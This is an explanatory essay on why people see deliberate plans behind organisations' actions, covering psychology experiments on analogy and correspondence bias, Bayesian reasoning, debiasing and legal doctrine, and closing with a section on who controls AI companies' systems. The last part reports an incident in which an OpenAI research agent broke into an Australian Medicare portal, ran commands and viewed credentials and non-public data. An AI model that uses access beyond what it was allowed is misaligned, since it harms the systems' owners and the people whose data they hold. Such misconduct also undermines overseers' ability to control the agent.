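In one experiment 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones as a test of recall, and then tried the puzzle. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Only 3 of the other 15 found it, and two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of the 43 points the researchers divided it into. Most of the students who failed could therefore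 have used the story if somebody had told them to, but they had no reason to think of it.

In another experiment, students memorised only the story of the general, so they had no irrelevant stories to distract them. The table compares their results with those of the first group and of students who had read no story.

| What the students had before solving the puzzle | Number of students | Found the solution |
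|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Three stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Three stories and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| One story, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students after a hint | 17 | 76% |

These groups are small, but the gap between 20% and 92% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students did significantly better with a hint. According to Pedone (2001), about 10% of participants in Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments solved the puzzle without a story, about 30% solved it with one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint.

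People apply a lesson more readily when the new case looks like the old one. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in statistics or computer programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next, but people do this much less often without prompting when the cases come from different fields and look different. If the same holds for organisations, a nurse who has seen muddle at one hospital will more readily expect it at another hospital than at a shipping company.

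The employee also finds the lesson hard to apply because she knows the two organisations from different sides. She remembers unanswered emails and overrunning meetings at the bank, but what she sees of the energy supplier is a letter and a printed leaflet. Even if the two firms were identical inside, her memories of the bank would look nothing like her view of the supplier. The bank's own letters to customers do resemble the leaflet, but she may never have read them as a customer would.

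Gick and Holyoak's students also knew that they had a problem to solve. The employee already has an explanation that satisfies her, so she has less reason to search her memory for another. In an experiment by Christensen and Schunn (2005), people who had left puzzles unsolved used relevant cues they came across later, without being told of the connection. This suggests that an open question helps. But when Gick and Holyoak had 20 students try the radiation puzzle before reading about the general, only 35% solved it after the story and before a hint, no better than the 41% of students who read the story first.

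Telling people the general principle may not be enough either. Needham and Begg (1991) report that students in Gick and Holyoak's later experiments rarely applied the solution to a new puzzle unprompted, even when the experimenter had stated the principle behind the story. Reading two stories with the same solution did produce spontaneous transfer, but another team found none when a new experimenter presented the puzzle in a different ink and typeface. Three stories worked better than one only if the students made specific comparisons among them. Someone who has worked for a bank, a school and a shipping company may therefore be better able to apply the lesson to an unfamiliar organisation than someone who has spent thirty years at one bank, provided she has thought about what the three had in common.

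### Knowing what most others do

A person who remembers the general lesson may still not apply it to the organisation in front of her. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) describes a 1975 study by Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida that shows how this can happen when people judge individuals. Nisbett and Borgida told people about an earlier experiment in which participants heard somebody, apparently in a nearby room, having what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. Most of those participants never helped, or helped only after a long delay.

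Nisbett and Borgida then asked people to predict whether a particular participant would have helped quickly. People who knew how most participants had behaved made the same predictions as people who did not. They were also just as likely to blame an unhelpful participant's personality, although they knew that most others had been equally unhelpful. According to reading notes on the website Margin Notes, 4 of the 15 participants helped, and the people making predictions had watched videos of two participants who seemed ordinary.

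"Most organisations are badly coordinated" is the same kind of information as "most participants didn't help". The employee could believe it and still make an exception for her energy supplier, which has a name and a logo and sent a letter that looks deliberate. If people treat organisations as they treated the participants in the videos, the right general belief will do little to improve their judgement of a particular organisation.

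*Swimming upstream against the fundamental attribution error* (Pietromonaco and Nisbett, 1982) came closer to testing whether people apply such a lesson to a new situation. Participants read about a study by John Darley and Daniel Batson in which being in a hurry strongly affected whether people helped someone in need, while several personality traits made no difference. They then predicted how much people would help in other, similar situations. They expected only slightly less help from someone in a hurry, and they still emphasised personality. A reader who has just learned how routines and rivalries shaped one government's decision might likewise explain the next government's decision by that government's character.

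Other psychologists, including Gary Wells and John Harvey in 1977, identified conditions in which people do use information about how most others behaved. Nisbett and colleagues give the example of a student who gets the top mark in an exam in which the whole class did almost as well. People don't think the student brilliant, because they infer from the class's results that the exam was easy, and this explains each student's mark. The lesson about organisations might also be easier to use if it named a cause. "It is hard to get two thousand people to act together" helps explain the energy supplier's behaviour as well as the bank's. Someone told only that "most organisations are a mess" can still assume that the supplier is an exception.

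### Learning from one vivid case

Other experiments suggest that the employee should generalise too much, if anything. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a story about the hardships of a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group nothing about how typical she was. The story changed readers' opinions of welfare recipients in general by about the same amount whether the researchers had called her typical or atypical. If one story about a stranger can do this, ten years of working at a muddled bank should change a person's opinion of organisations in general.

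One possible reason people don't apply the lesson to unfamiliar organisations is that they are rarely asked what organisations in general are like. Hamill and her colleagues asked their readers about welfare recipients in general, and the question may have told them what the story was relevant to, as Gick and Holyoak's hint did. If somebody asked a bank employee about organisations in general, she might answer that they are all disorganised, and still assume the next morning that a leaflet from an unfamiliar one is part of a plan.

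The readers also had an obvious group to generalise to. The employee, by contrast, can treat the muddle as a fact about her manager, her department, her bank, banks in general or all organisations, and the narrower conclusions are more useful to her at work. If she knows that one manager never answers emails, she can telephone instead. The conclusion about all organisations would help her mainly when she reads about places where she has never worked.

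People can be much less cautious when they generalise from themselves. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked participants to estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. Participants relied too heavily on their own answers, even when the researchers had taught them about this bias, told them how many people really agreed, or both. Yet people apparently don't assume that strangers' workplaces are as muddled as their own. This may be because they see their opinions as a normal response to the world but think the muddle is somebody's fault.

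These explanations remain conjectures because none of the experiments was about organisations. The failure to generalise is also poorly measured, since the evidence for it is mostly remarks by observers such as Jervis and Kissinger. Some employees surely expect every other organisation to be as disorderly as their own.

### Whether one employer is too small a sample

The employee may be right not to generalise. She knows one organisation out of millions and did not choose it at random. Nisbett and colleagues note that a generalisation deserves more confidence when it rests on many instances, the sample is unbiased and the things being sampled vary little. Organisations vary enormously, from parish councils to navies, and knowledge of a single bank meets none of these conditions.

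That is a reason to change her mind only a little, and we can calculate how much. Let *p* be the share of organisations that are tightly coordinated. This is a simplification, because coordination comes in degrees and can differ from one decision to another. Someone who thinks, without being certain, that most organisations are tightly coordinated might have a belief described by Beta(8, 2), a distribution that spreads belief over the possible values of *p*. Its two numbers work like counts of coordinated and uncoordinated organisations, and its mean is the first number divided by their sum, here 8/10 = 0.80.

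Each organisation that she comes to know from inside adds one to the appropriate count. If she works for three and finds all of them uncoordinated, her belief becomes Beta(8, 5) and its mean falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. If she treats each as an exception, she adds nothing and stays at 0.80. Yet her original belief gave three organisations picked at random only a small chance of all being uncoordinated:

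(2/10) × (3/11) × (4/12) ≈ 0.018,

or 1 in 55. By calling them exceptions, she keeps her belief unchanged after seeing something that it made very unlikely.

How she came to know the three organisations can still justify a smaller change. If she is a consultant whom only troubled firms invite, she will find muddle at each of them whatever the value of *p*, so she learns nothing about organisations in general from her three cases and should stay at 0.80. Huising's study has a milder form of the same problem, because its firms had already decided that they needed redesigning. Ordinary employees could have the opposite bias, because people who leave chaotic workplaces quickly will know more about the orderly ones where they stayed.

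The three may also count for less than three separate cases. If they are subsidiaries of one company, with the same software and managers, she should perhaps count them as one, which gives a mean of 8/11, or about 0.73. If they are all small charities and she wants to know about ministries and armies, she could count each as a fraction *w* of a case, which makes the mean 8/(10 + 3*w*). Even if she counts each as a quarter of a case, the mean falls to about 0.74.

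She could also have started with much better evidence. A Beta(80, 20) belief would begin at the same 0.80 but drop only to 80/103, or about 0.78, after three uncoordinated cases. That belief would require evidence worth about a hundred cases, and most people know nearly all organisations only from outside.

Outside views are a poor basis for such a strong belief. Imagine that 95% of tightly coordinated organisations look coordinated from outside, and that 70% of the others do too. If only 40% of organisations were in fact tightly coordinated, the share that looked coordinated would be

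0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.80.

These percentages are invented, but they show how a person could arrive at 0.80 by observing organisations accurately from outside when the true share was 0.40. The objection that one employer is a small sample therefore applies to only part of her evidence. Her view of other organisations may come from a large sample and still be badly wrong, because adding more outside views doesn't correct an error they all share.

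Her own case counts for more the less she knows about others. Krueger and Clement mention an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that it can be statistically appropriate to use knowledge of oneself to estimate what other people are like. The same reasoning applies to using knowledge of one's own employer to estimate what other organisations are like. Someone who thought every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely would start with the belief Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 0.50. After one uncoordinated employer, the mean should fall to 1/3.

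To treat a case as an exception, she needs a reason that does not depend on how the case turned out. "I can learn little about armies from small charities" is such a reason if she would also have said it about three well-run charities. If she would instead have counted those three in full, they could have raised her mean to 11/13, or about 0.85, while no number of muddled charities could have lowered it.

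The size of the change matters most when she has little other evidence. If a tightly coordinated supplier and a loose one are equally likely to send the tariff letter and the leaflet, receiving them should not change the belief she started with. At 0.80 the odds that the supplier is tightly coordinated are 4 to 1, and at 0.62 they are 1.6 to 1. Tight coordination is more likely than not in both cases, but at 1.6 to 1 she has a good reason to find out who sent the leaflet before she complains about it.

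## Why knowing about the mistake does not stop it

Suppose the bank employee does remember the lesson and applies it to her energy supplier. When she opens the company's envelope, she recalls the two letters at her own bank and tells herself that different offices may have sent the tariff notice and the leaflet. That evening she still makes the mistake, complaining to a friend that the company timed the leaflet to soften the increase.

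Psychologists have studied a similar failure in judgements about individuals. *Correspondence bias* is the tendency to explain what people do by their dispositions, such as their character or opinions, even when the situation accounts for it. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, described four ways it can arise. An observer may not notice the situation, may misjudge how strongly it affects people, may see the behaviour as more extreme than it was, or may start to allow for the situation but stop too soon, which they called incomplete correction. Incomplete correction can mislead even someone who knows all the relevant facts.

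### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. Each essay either defended or criticised Castro. Some students were told that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that the exam question had specified it. All the students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Their average estimates were as follows.

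| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question dictated the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If the students had ignored essays written to order, the two estimates in the bottom row would have been about the same, but half of the difference remained. Estimates for the dictated pro-Castro essay varied far more than those in any other group, so some students probably discounted the essay almost entirely while others took it nearly at face value.

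Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had overlooked the instruction, so they ran the experiment again with speeches for a college debate. Students who read a pro-Castro speech that the team's adviser had assigned rated the debater's freedom at only 2.08 on average, where 7 meant complete freedom. Across all the assigned speeches, students still rated the debater's attitude at 41.3 if he had argued for Castro and 23.7 if he had argued against.

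Some of these students had first written an assigned speech themselves, which made no systematic difference. Those who had written a pro-Castro speech rated the writer of another at 43.8, compared with 38.6 among students who had written nothing. With only eight and seven students in these groups, the gap means little, but the experience didn't seem to help. This result is the closest experimental parallel to Jervis's remark that leaders see a tidy plan behind another state's policy while knowing that no such plan explains their own.

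Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) list many later experiments that reproduced the basic result, which Jones called "a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology". It is less certain that the result reflects a mistake in reasoning. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, showed that an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer only if whoever assigns the sides ignores the writers' own opinions and the instruction affects supporters and opponents equally.

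Jennings put this into a model. Let attitudes run from −4 (against) to 4 (in favour), and suppose that a writer with attitude *a*, told to argue for position *p*, tends to produce an essay at position

*a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*,

where *s* is the strength of the instruction, from 0 for no pressure to 1 for complete pressure. If *p* is 2 and *s* is 0.5, an opponent at −2 tends to write a neutral essay at 0, and a supporter at 2 tends to write one at 2. Suppose essays scatter around these positions with a standard deviation of 1. An essay at 2 is then about 7.4 times as likely to come from the supporter. A reader who had thought that one writer in ten was such a supporter, and the rest such opponents, should now think the chance is about 45%. If *s* were 0.9, the essay would be only 1.08 times as likely to come from the supporter, and the reader should go no higher than 11%.

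A reader who thinks the instruction was weak can therefore be reasoning consistently, but he will still often be wrong. Jennings cites research in which people read essays that other participants had actually written to order, and judged the writers' views to be closer to the essays than the writers themselves did. Jennings fitted the model closely to new data by trying different values of *s*, so the close fit doesn't show how strong the readers thought the instruction was.

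The same belief could keep a customer suspicious of his bank after he learns that its charges follow an annual timetable. He may think the bank could have changed the timetable if it had wanted to. He would then be treating the timetable as an instruction that the bank could override, which makes sense only if somebody there was paying attention and had the power to change it.

### Too busy to make the correction

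Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, proposed that people fail to correct a first judgement because correcting it takes more effort than making it. For example, an observer sees a man shouting, concludes almost at once that he is aggressive, and only then takes into account that somebody has just driven into his car. Being busy with something else should interfere more with this correction than with the first judgement.

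To test this, they showed 47 women at the University of Texas seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger, in five of which she looked anxious. Subtitles gave the topic of each conversation. Half of the viewers saw topics such as public humiliation and sexual fantasies under the anxious clips, which would explain her nerves. The other half saw only ordinary topics, such as world travel. Some viewers in each half also had to memorise the topics. All the viewers then rated how anxious the woman was in daily life, on a 13-point scale.

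Viewers with nothing to memorise rated her anxiety at 7.8 if the topics were embarrassing and 10.3 if they were ordinary, so they had made some allowance for the conversation. Viewers who were memorising the topics rated it at 8.9 and 9.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet they remembered the topics better than the other viewers did, so they had the excuse for her behaviour in mind and didn't use it. Among those memorising embarrassing topics, the ones who remembered most also tended to rate her as the most anxious.

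In a second experiment, students listened to a man reading a speech for or against abortion, and knew that the researchers had assigned him his side. Some of the listeners expected to have to write an assigned speech later. Those who did not expect this rated his real attitude as 3.3 points more favourable to legal abortion, on a 13-point scale, when he had argued for it than when he had argued against it. Among those who did, the difference was 6.4 points. Although they were about to face the same constraint as the speaker, they allowed for it less than the other listeners did, and were just as sure of their judgements.

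Both experiments were small, with between 10 and 13 people in each group. Gilbert and colleagues also excluded from the second experiment 16 participants who suspected that the speaker was not really in the next room. The results fit the idea that correction uses up limited mental resources, but the researchers acknowledged that other explanations would fit too. They described correspondence bias as reliable but very small, which is hard to reconcile with the Castro essays, where half of the difference remained.

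They also suggested that people may learn to correct automatically in familiar settings. That could explain why the bank employee thinks of the two teams as soon as a customer complains about the letters, but has to make an effort to think of separate offices at her energy supplier. She can easily skip that effort when she is reading her post and cooking dinner.

### From individuals to organisations

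None of these experiments asked anyone to judge an organisation. To apply them to the bank, we have to assume that a customer quickly infers a purpose from what the bank does and must then make an effort to allow for its routines, bargains and accidents. This is plausible, because the brain regions people use to think about other minds are about as active when they think about groups as when they think about individuals. But there is evidence that people form impressions of groups more slowly and less confidently than of individuals, so the quick inference may be weaker for a bank than for a nervous woman on a screen.

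The comparison is also inexact because the exam question put pressure on the writer from outside, whereas a bank's routines are part of the bank. A customer who learns that the fee rose because of the accounting calendar still attributes the increase to a feature of the bank. He only needs to correct his belief that the bank as a whole meant the two letters to go together.

### Awareness and the blind spot

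In his 1999 book for the CIA, Heuer compared cognitive biases to optical illusions. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. He argued that a biased judgement likewise remains convincing to someone who fully understands the bias, and that awareness alone doesn't make the judgement more accurate.

Heuer gave too little evidence for this. He noted that most of the people in the experiments he relied on were experts, such as physicians and research directors, and that he had repeated some of the simpler experiments with military officers. This suggests that experts have the biases too, but not that learning about a bias fails to help. The comparison with an optical illusion also gives some hope, because a carpenter who trusts her ruler can cut the wood correctly even while the lines still look unequal. The bank's customer, however, has no similar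 way to check his impression.

Awareness can sometimes be enough to prevent a mistake. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, reports that experts make most of the same reasoning errors as novices, and that most of these errors persist despite attempts to remove them. But she also describes a 1983 study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore in which people who answered the telephone said they were happier with their lives when the weather was good. If the caller asked about the weather first, the weather no longer affected their answers. These people could set aside one specific influence. The employee knows only that people tend to see plans where there are none, so she can't tell how much of her suspicion comes from that tendency and how much from the leaflet.

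People may also accept that a bias is common without believing it affects them. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they and the average American showed eight biases, including a form of correspondence bias in which people blame victims for their misfortunes. The students rated themselves at 5.31 and the average American at 6.75. Students in a later class rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85.

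In another of their studies, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better overall than the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. After these students read that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way, the researchers asked them how an objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Only 24% said it would be less flattering, while 63% thought they had been accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of them may well have been better than average, so no individual answer proves a blind spot, but it is very unlikely that so many were right.

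Feldman and others later repeated two of these studies in three experiments with a total of 969 people, after publishing their plans. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, a large difference. Unlike the Stanford students, they also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination. That casts some doubt on Pronin and colleagues' explanation that people claim immunity mainly to failings they can't observe in themselves.

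People eventually discover some of their mistakes. Spellman describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a group on a school textbook about judgement. The members expected to finish in between 18 months and two and a half years, but they took eight years. A customer who misreads two letters from his bank gets no such feedback. He changes banks or forgets about it, and nobody tells him which teams were involved. Even feedback may not be enough, since Pronin and her colleagues joked that admitting to their own missed deadlines had not stopped them from missing more.

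### What keeps restoring the impression

The customer who has corrected his impression will soon read that another bank "wants to win back savers". English lets an organisation's name be the subject of such a verb, and headlines are too short to list the members of a committee. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky found in 2010 that this kind of wording can affect blame. Their participants read about a woman who accidentally caused a restaurant fire, and held her more responsible when the report said that she had toppled a candle than when it said that the candle had toppled. The study was about an individual, so it only suggests how readers respond to "the bank raised its fees".

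Lawyers have practical reasons to talk in the same way. A company can own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name, so a supplier doesn't have to sue a thousand shareholders. Courts have sometimes gone further. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and an American appeals court approved an instruction that the jury could treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. If one clerk knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the jury could treat the bank as knowing both, even if neither clerk had told the other.

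British judges took a different view in *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop ran out of washing powder at the advertised reduced price, and an assistant put out full-price packets without the manager noticing. The House of Lords held that the manager was not part of the company's "directing mind and will", so Tesco could blame him and escape conviction. The phrase still implies that a company has a mind, but a court applying it has to decide whose mind that is.

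People who have been harmed usually want somebody to answer for it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result. An angry customer can get around this problem by blaming the organisation, because its name is on the letter and covers everybody who might be guilty. Most people who read about the company board thought it had intended the harm, even when every director had opposed the programme.

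Naming the real decision-makers also takes time and carries legal risk. A reporter would have to find out who sat on the pricing team, and if she named the wrong person, her newspaper might have to pay damages. The bank has little reason to help her, since a statement beginning "we regret" protects the individuals who made the decision. She has perhaps an hour to write the story, and "the bank" is short, safe to print and accurate, though incomplete.

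### Responsibility without a single mind

The customer is often right to blame the bank, even when its teams coordinate badly. If a delivery driver carelessly injures a cyclist at work, his employer usually has to pay, although nobody thinks the company wanted the accident. The company can afford the compensation, profits from the deliveries, and can train its drivers.

The case for holding an organisation liable can be even stronger when it is disunited. In the Bank of New England case, the court reasoned that corporations divide knowledge among their employees, and it would not let them escape liability by pleading that no single employee had known enough. A bank that must pay for what its clerks jointly failed to do has a reason to make them talk to each other. A fine may be unfair to shareholders and staff who had no say, but its effects can justify it without any claim that the bank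 has a mind.

This justification does not extend to explaining or predicting an organisation's behaviour. A customer who is owed compensation would still need further evidence to call the bank's apology a trick or to predict what the bank will do next.

### Training and structured methods

If general awareness does little, practice might do more. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). The experiments covered six biases, including correspondence bias and the bias blind spot. Some participants watched a training video. Others played a computer game that let them make biased judgements, then gave them feedback and practice. The games reduced participants' bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times.

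These results are encouraging for a single session, but the participants knew they were taking part in research about bias. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore tested whether training helped when nothing reminded people of it. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, they gave a similar game to 290 graduate students, who also had to solve a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The students' timetables determined whether they played the game before or after the case. They reported that students who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution.

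That study measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, rather than correspondence bias, and a classroom case differs from a decision at work. A 2021 review by Johan Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that had measured the effects of training after at least two weeks, and only one of these had tested whether people applied it in a different setting. The review concluded that there was too little evidence that such training improves decisions in everyday life. Training may also help least the people who are surest of their own objectivity. Yang, Hitti and colleagues (2025), in *Judgement and Decision Making*, cite a finding that people with a strong bias blind spot are less receptive to training against other biases.

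Intelligence agencies have tried to build the correction into analysts' work. Heuer devised a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, then rejects the explanations with the most evidence against them. She would find the bank's two letters as consistent with a plan as with two separate teams, and so see that they don't help her decide between those explanations.

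The method has performed less well in trials than this example suggests. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on the same invented problem with or without it. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and some signs that it made analysts' judgements less consistent. An analyst also has to think of the explanations herself, because the table only organises them.

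More modest changes may help with correspondence bias itself. The paper *Correspondence Bias* reports that making information about the situation easier to process reduced the bias in the people most prone to it. According to *Adjusting for the correspondence bias* (2006), people who often doubt their ability to understand others' behaviour were more likely to correct their first impressions. Both findings concern judgements of individuals, but they suggest that someone judging an organisation might do better if she had its constraints written down in front of her and doubted her first explanation.

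### Rewriting a headline

One practical method is to replace the organisation's name with the people who made the decision. For each act in a report, the reader writes down which office made the decision, what authority it had, what its staff knew at the time, and who could have overruled them. Suppose a newspaper reports the bank's two letters under the headline "Bank says sorry for confusing fees days after raising them". With help from the woman who works at the bank, a reader might fill in the following table.

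| | Higher overdraft charge | Letter of apology |
|---|---|---|
| Which office decided? | Pricing team, in the spring | Complaints team, after a bad quarter |
| What authority did it have? | To set charges for the new accounting year | To write to customers once the lawyers approve |
| What did it know? | Nothing about the apology | Nothing about the increase |
| Who could have overruled it? | Head of retail banking | Head of retail banking |

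The headline becomes "Complaints team apologises for confusing fees, unaware that pricing team has raised one". This is worse as a headline, but it no longer implies that the bank timed the apology. The table also shows that a plan could have come from the head of retail banking, who could have stopped either letter, so the reader needs to know whether she had seen both. The customer's suspicion would look much stronger if she had approved them in the same week. Even if she had seen neither, she might still deserve blame for running a department in which nobody compares the letters it sends to customers.

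Most readers don't know anyone at the bank and would have to leave nearly every box empty, but the empty boxes are useful because they show where "the bank" was standing in for something the reader didn't know. Readers may instead fill the boxes with plausible guesses, and so replace the plan they had imagined with a muddle they have also imagined. The method is also slow, so it makes sense only when something depends on the answer, such as an accusation or a prediction.

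No published trial appears to have tested this method. A fair trial would randomly assign some readers to fill in the table and ask all of them to judge decisions whose history is now known from archives. Some of these decisions would have to be real plans, such as Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. Otherwise, readers who had only learned to answer "muddle" every time would get a perfect score.

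## Who controls an AI company's systems

The questions about the bank's letters also apply to a sentence such as "Anthropic controls Claude". Anthropic is an American company, and Claude is the AI system it sells. The sentence is accurate enough for a customer who wants a refund, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether Anthropic would switch Claude off in an emergency, or for blaming its chief executive for something Claude wrote.

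Control of an AI system is the ability to decide what to train it to do, who may use it, and whether to release, change or stop it. One person could make all these decisions, but in a large company several people usually make them, and outsiders can interfere with most of them.

### The powers inside "controls"

Engineers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it until it does well on the tasks they set, so whoever picks the tasks and allocates the computers largely determines what the system will be able to do. Somebody also writes rules for how the system should behave, in a document that companies call a constitution or a model specification. The people who write it have less control than they may seem to, because training can produce a system that breaks the rules.

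An AI system's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run or retrain the system, so an engineer who can copy them may be able to do so without any director's approval. Other people approve the system's release and decide which safeguards it needs. Shutting down a running system takes someone who notices a problem and has permission to act, and at night that is more likely to be an engineer on duty than the chief executive.

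Outsiders have leverage over all these people. Investors can withhold money, cloud companies can withhold computing power, courts can forbid a practice, and governments can stop buying the company's products or threaten to take it over. Although none of these outsiders writes Claude's rules, any of them can make a rule hard to keep.

Anthropic had to describe some of these arrangements in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds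 that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can influence Claude only through the directors they choose, who supervise the executives.

| Who | What they can decide | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Who fills most of the board's seats | Run the company or set its strategy |
| Co-founders, voting together | Who fills the other seats, and most shareholder votes | Choose the trust's directors |
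| Directors | Who runs the company, and under what supervision | Check every decision about Claude |
| Executives and staff | How to build, train, release and price Claude | Keep their jobs if the board wants them gone |
| Public shareholders | Whether to buy or sell | Outvote the co-founders |

The trustees can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to appoint directors willing to do it. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but it could be a slow one for a trustee who dislikes a planned release.

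Cloud companies have a different kind of power, which comes from supplying computers. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock that normally carries no votes. Both companies also rent computers to Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). A supplier that cut Anthropic off could halt much of its work, but would also lose one of its largest customers and damage its own investment.

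Even when a rule about release is written down, someone has to judge whether it applies. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing development if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for Anthropic to drop that commitment, as saying it had put enormous pressure on people to find that their models lacked the dangerous abilities. He did not say that anyone had given in, but the people who tested the models could in practice decide whether the rule applied.

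At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a non-profit foundation has appointed the directors of the business since October 2025 and can remove them. One of the foundation's committees can hold back a release on safety grounds. Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal group assesses powerful models and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

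On Friday 17 November 2023, an earlier OpenAI board tested how far its formal authority went by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed a non-profit that controlled the business, and no shareholder could overrule it. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computers, but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

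By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Late on Tuesday the company announced a deal for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

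OpenAI fired Sam Altman and rehired him within five days, which from the headlines looked like one person changing her mind. The board decided to fire him, and staff and Microsoft then put it under enough pressure to reverse the decision, although the directors' legal rights had not changed. An outside law firm concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

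The directors could have held out, but they would then have controlled the existing models at a company with almost nobody left to run them or train new ones, while Microsoft employed the people who could. Their authority over the chief executive depended on employees being willing to keep working without him.

The letter makes the staff look more united than they may have been. Some admired Altman, some feared for the company, and many stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others may have signed because their colleagues had. These differences mattered little to the board, since people with different motives can carry out the same threat.

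Boards of other companies dismiss chief executives without losing their staff. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because they had rare skills and an offer from a company with the computers they needed. Without that offer, the board's dismissal of its chief executive might have stood.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI system broke into an Australian government website, apparently without anyone at the company intending it. The system was an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by visiting websites and running programs. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria.

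Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released on 23 November. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, retrieved non-public data, and created a small test file.

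OpenAI told the Australians it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials such as passwords, but Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent did look at credentials.

A headline could accurately read "OpenAI hacked Medicare in June and told Australia in September". Readers would probably conclude that the company had kept quiet for nearly three months. The dates below are in Australian time; the breach occurred on 18 June US time.

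| Date | What happened | Who seems to have known by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old runs | At least that team |
| 10 September | The team emails a public inbox for security tips | Nobody at the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | Those staff |
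| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | Senior managers and the national cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | A minister's staff tell the Prime Minister's office | The Prime Minister's office |

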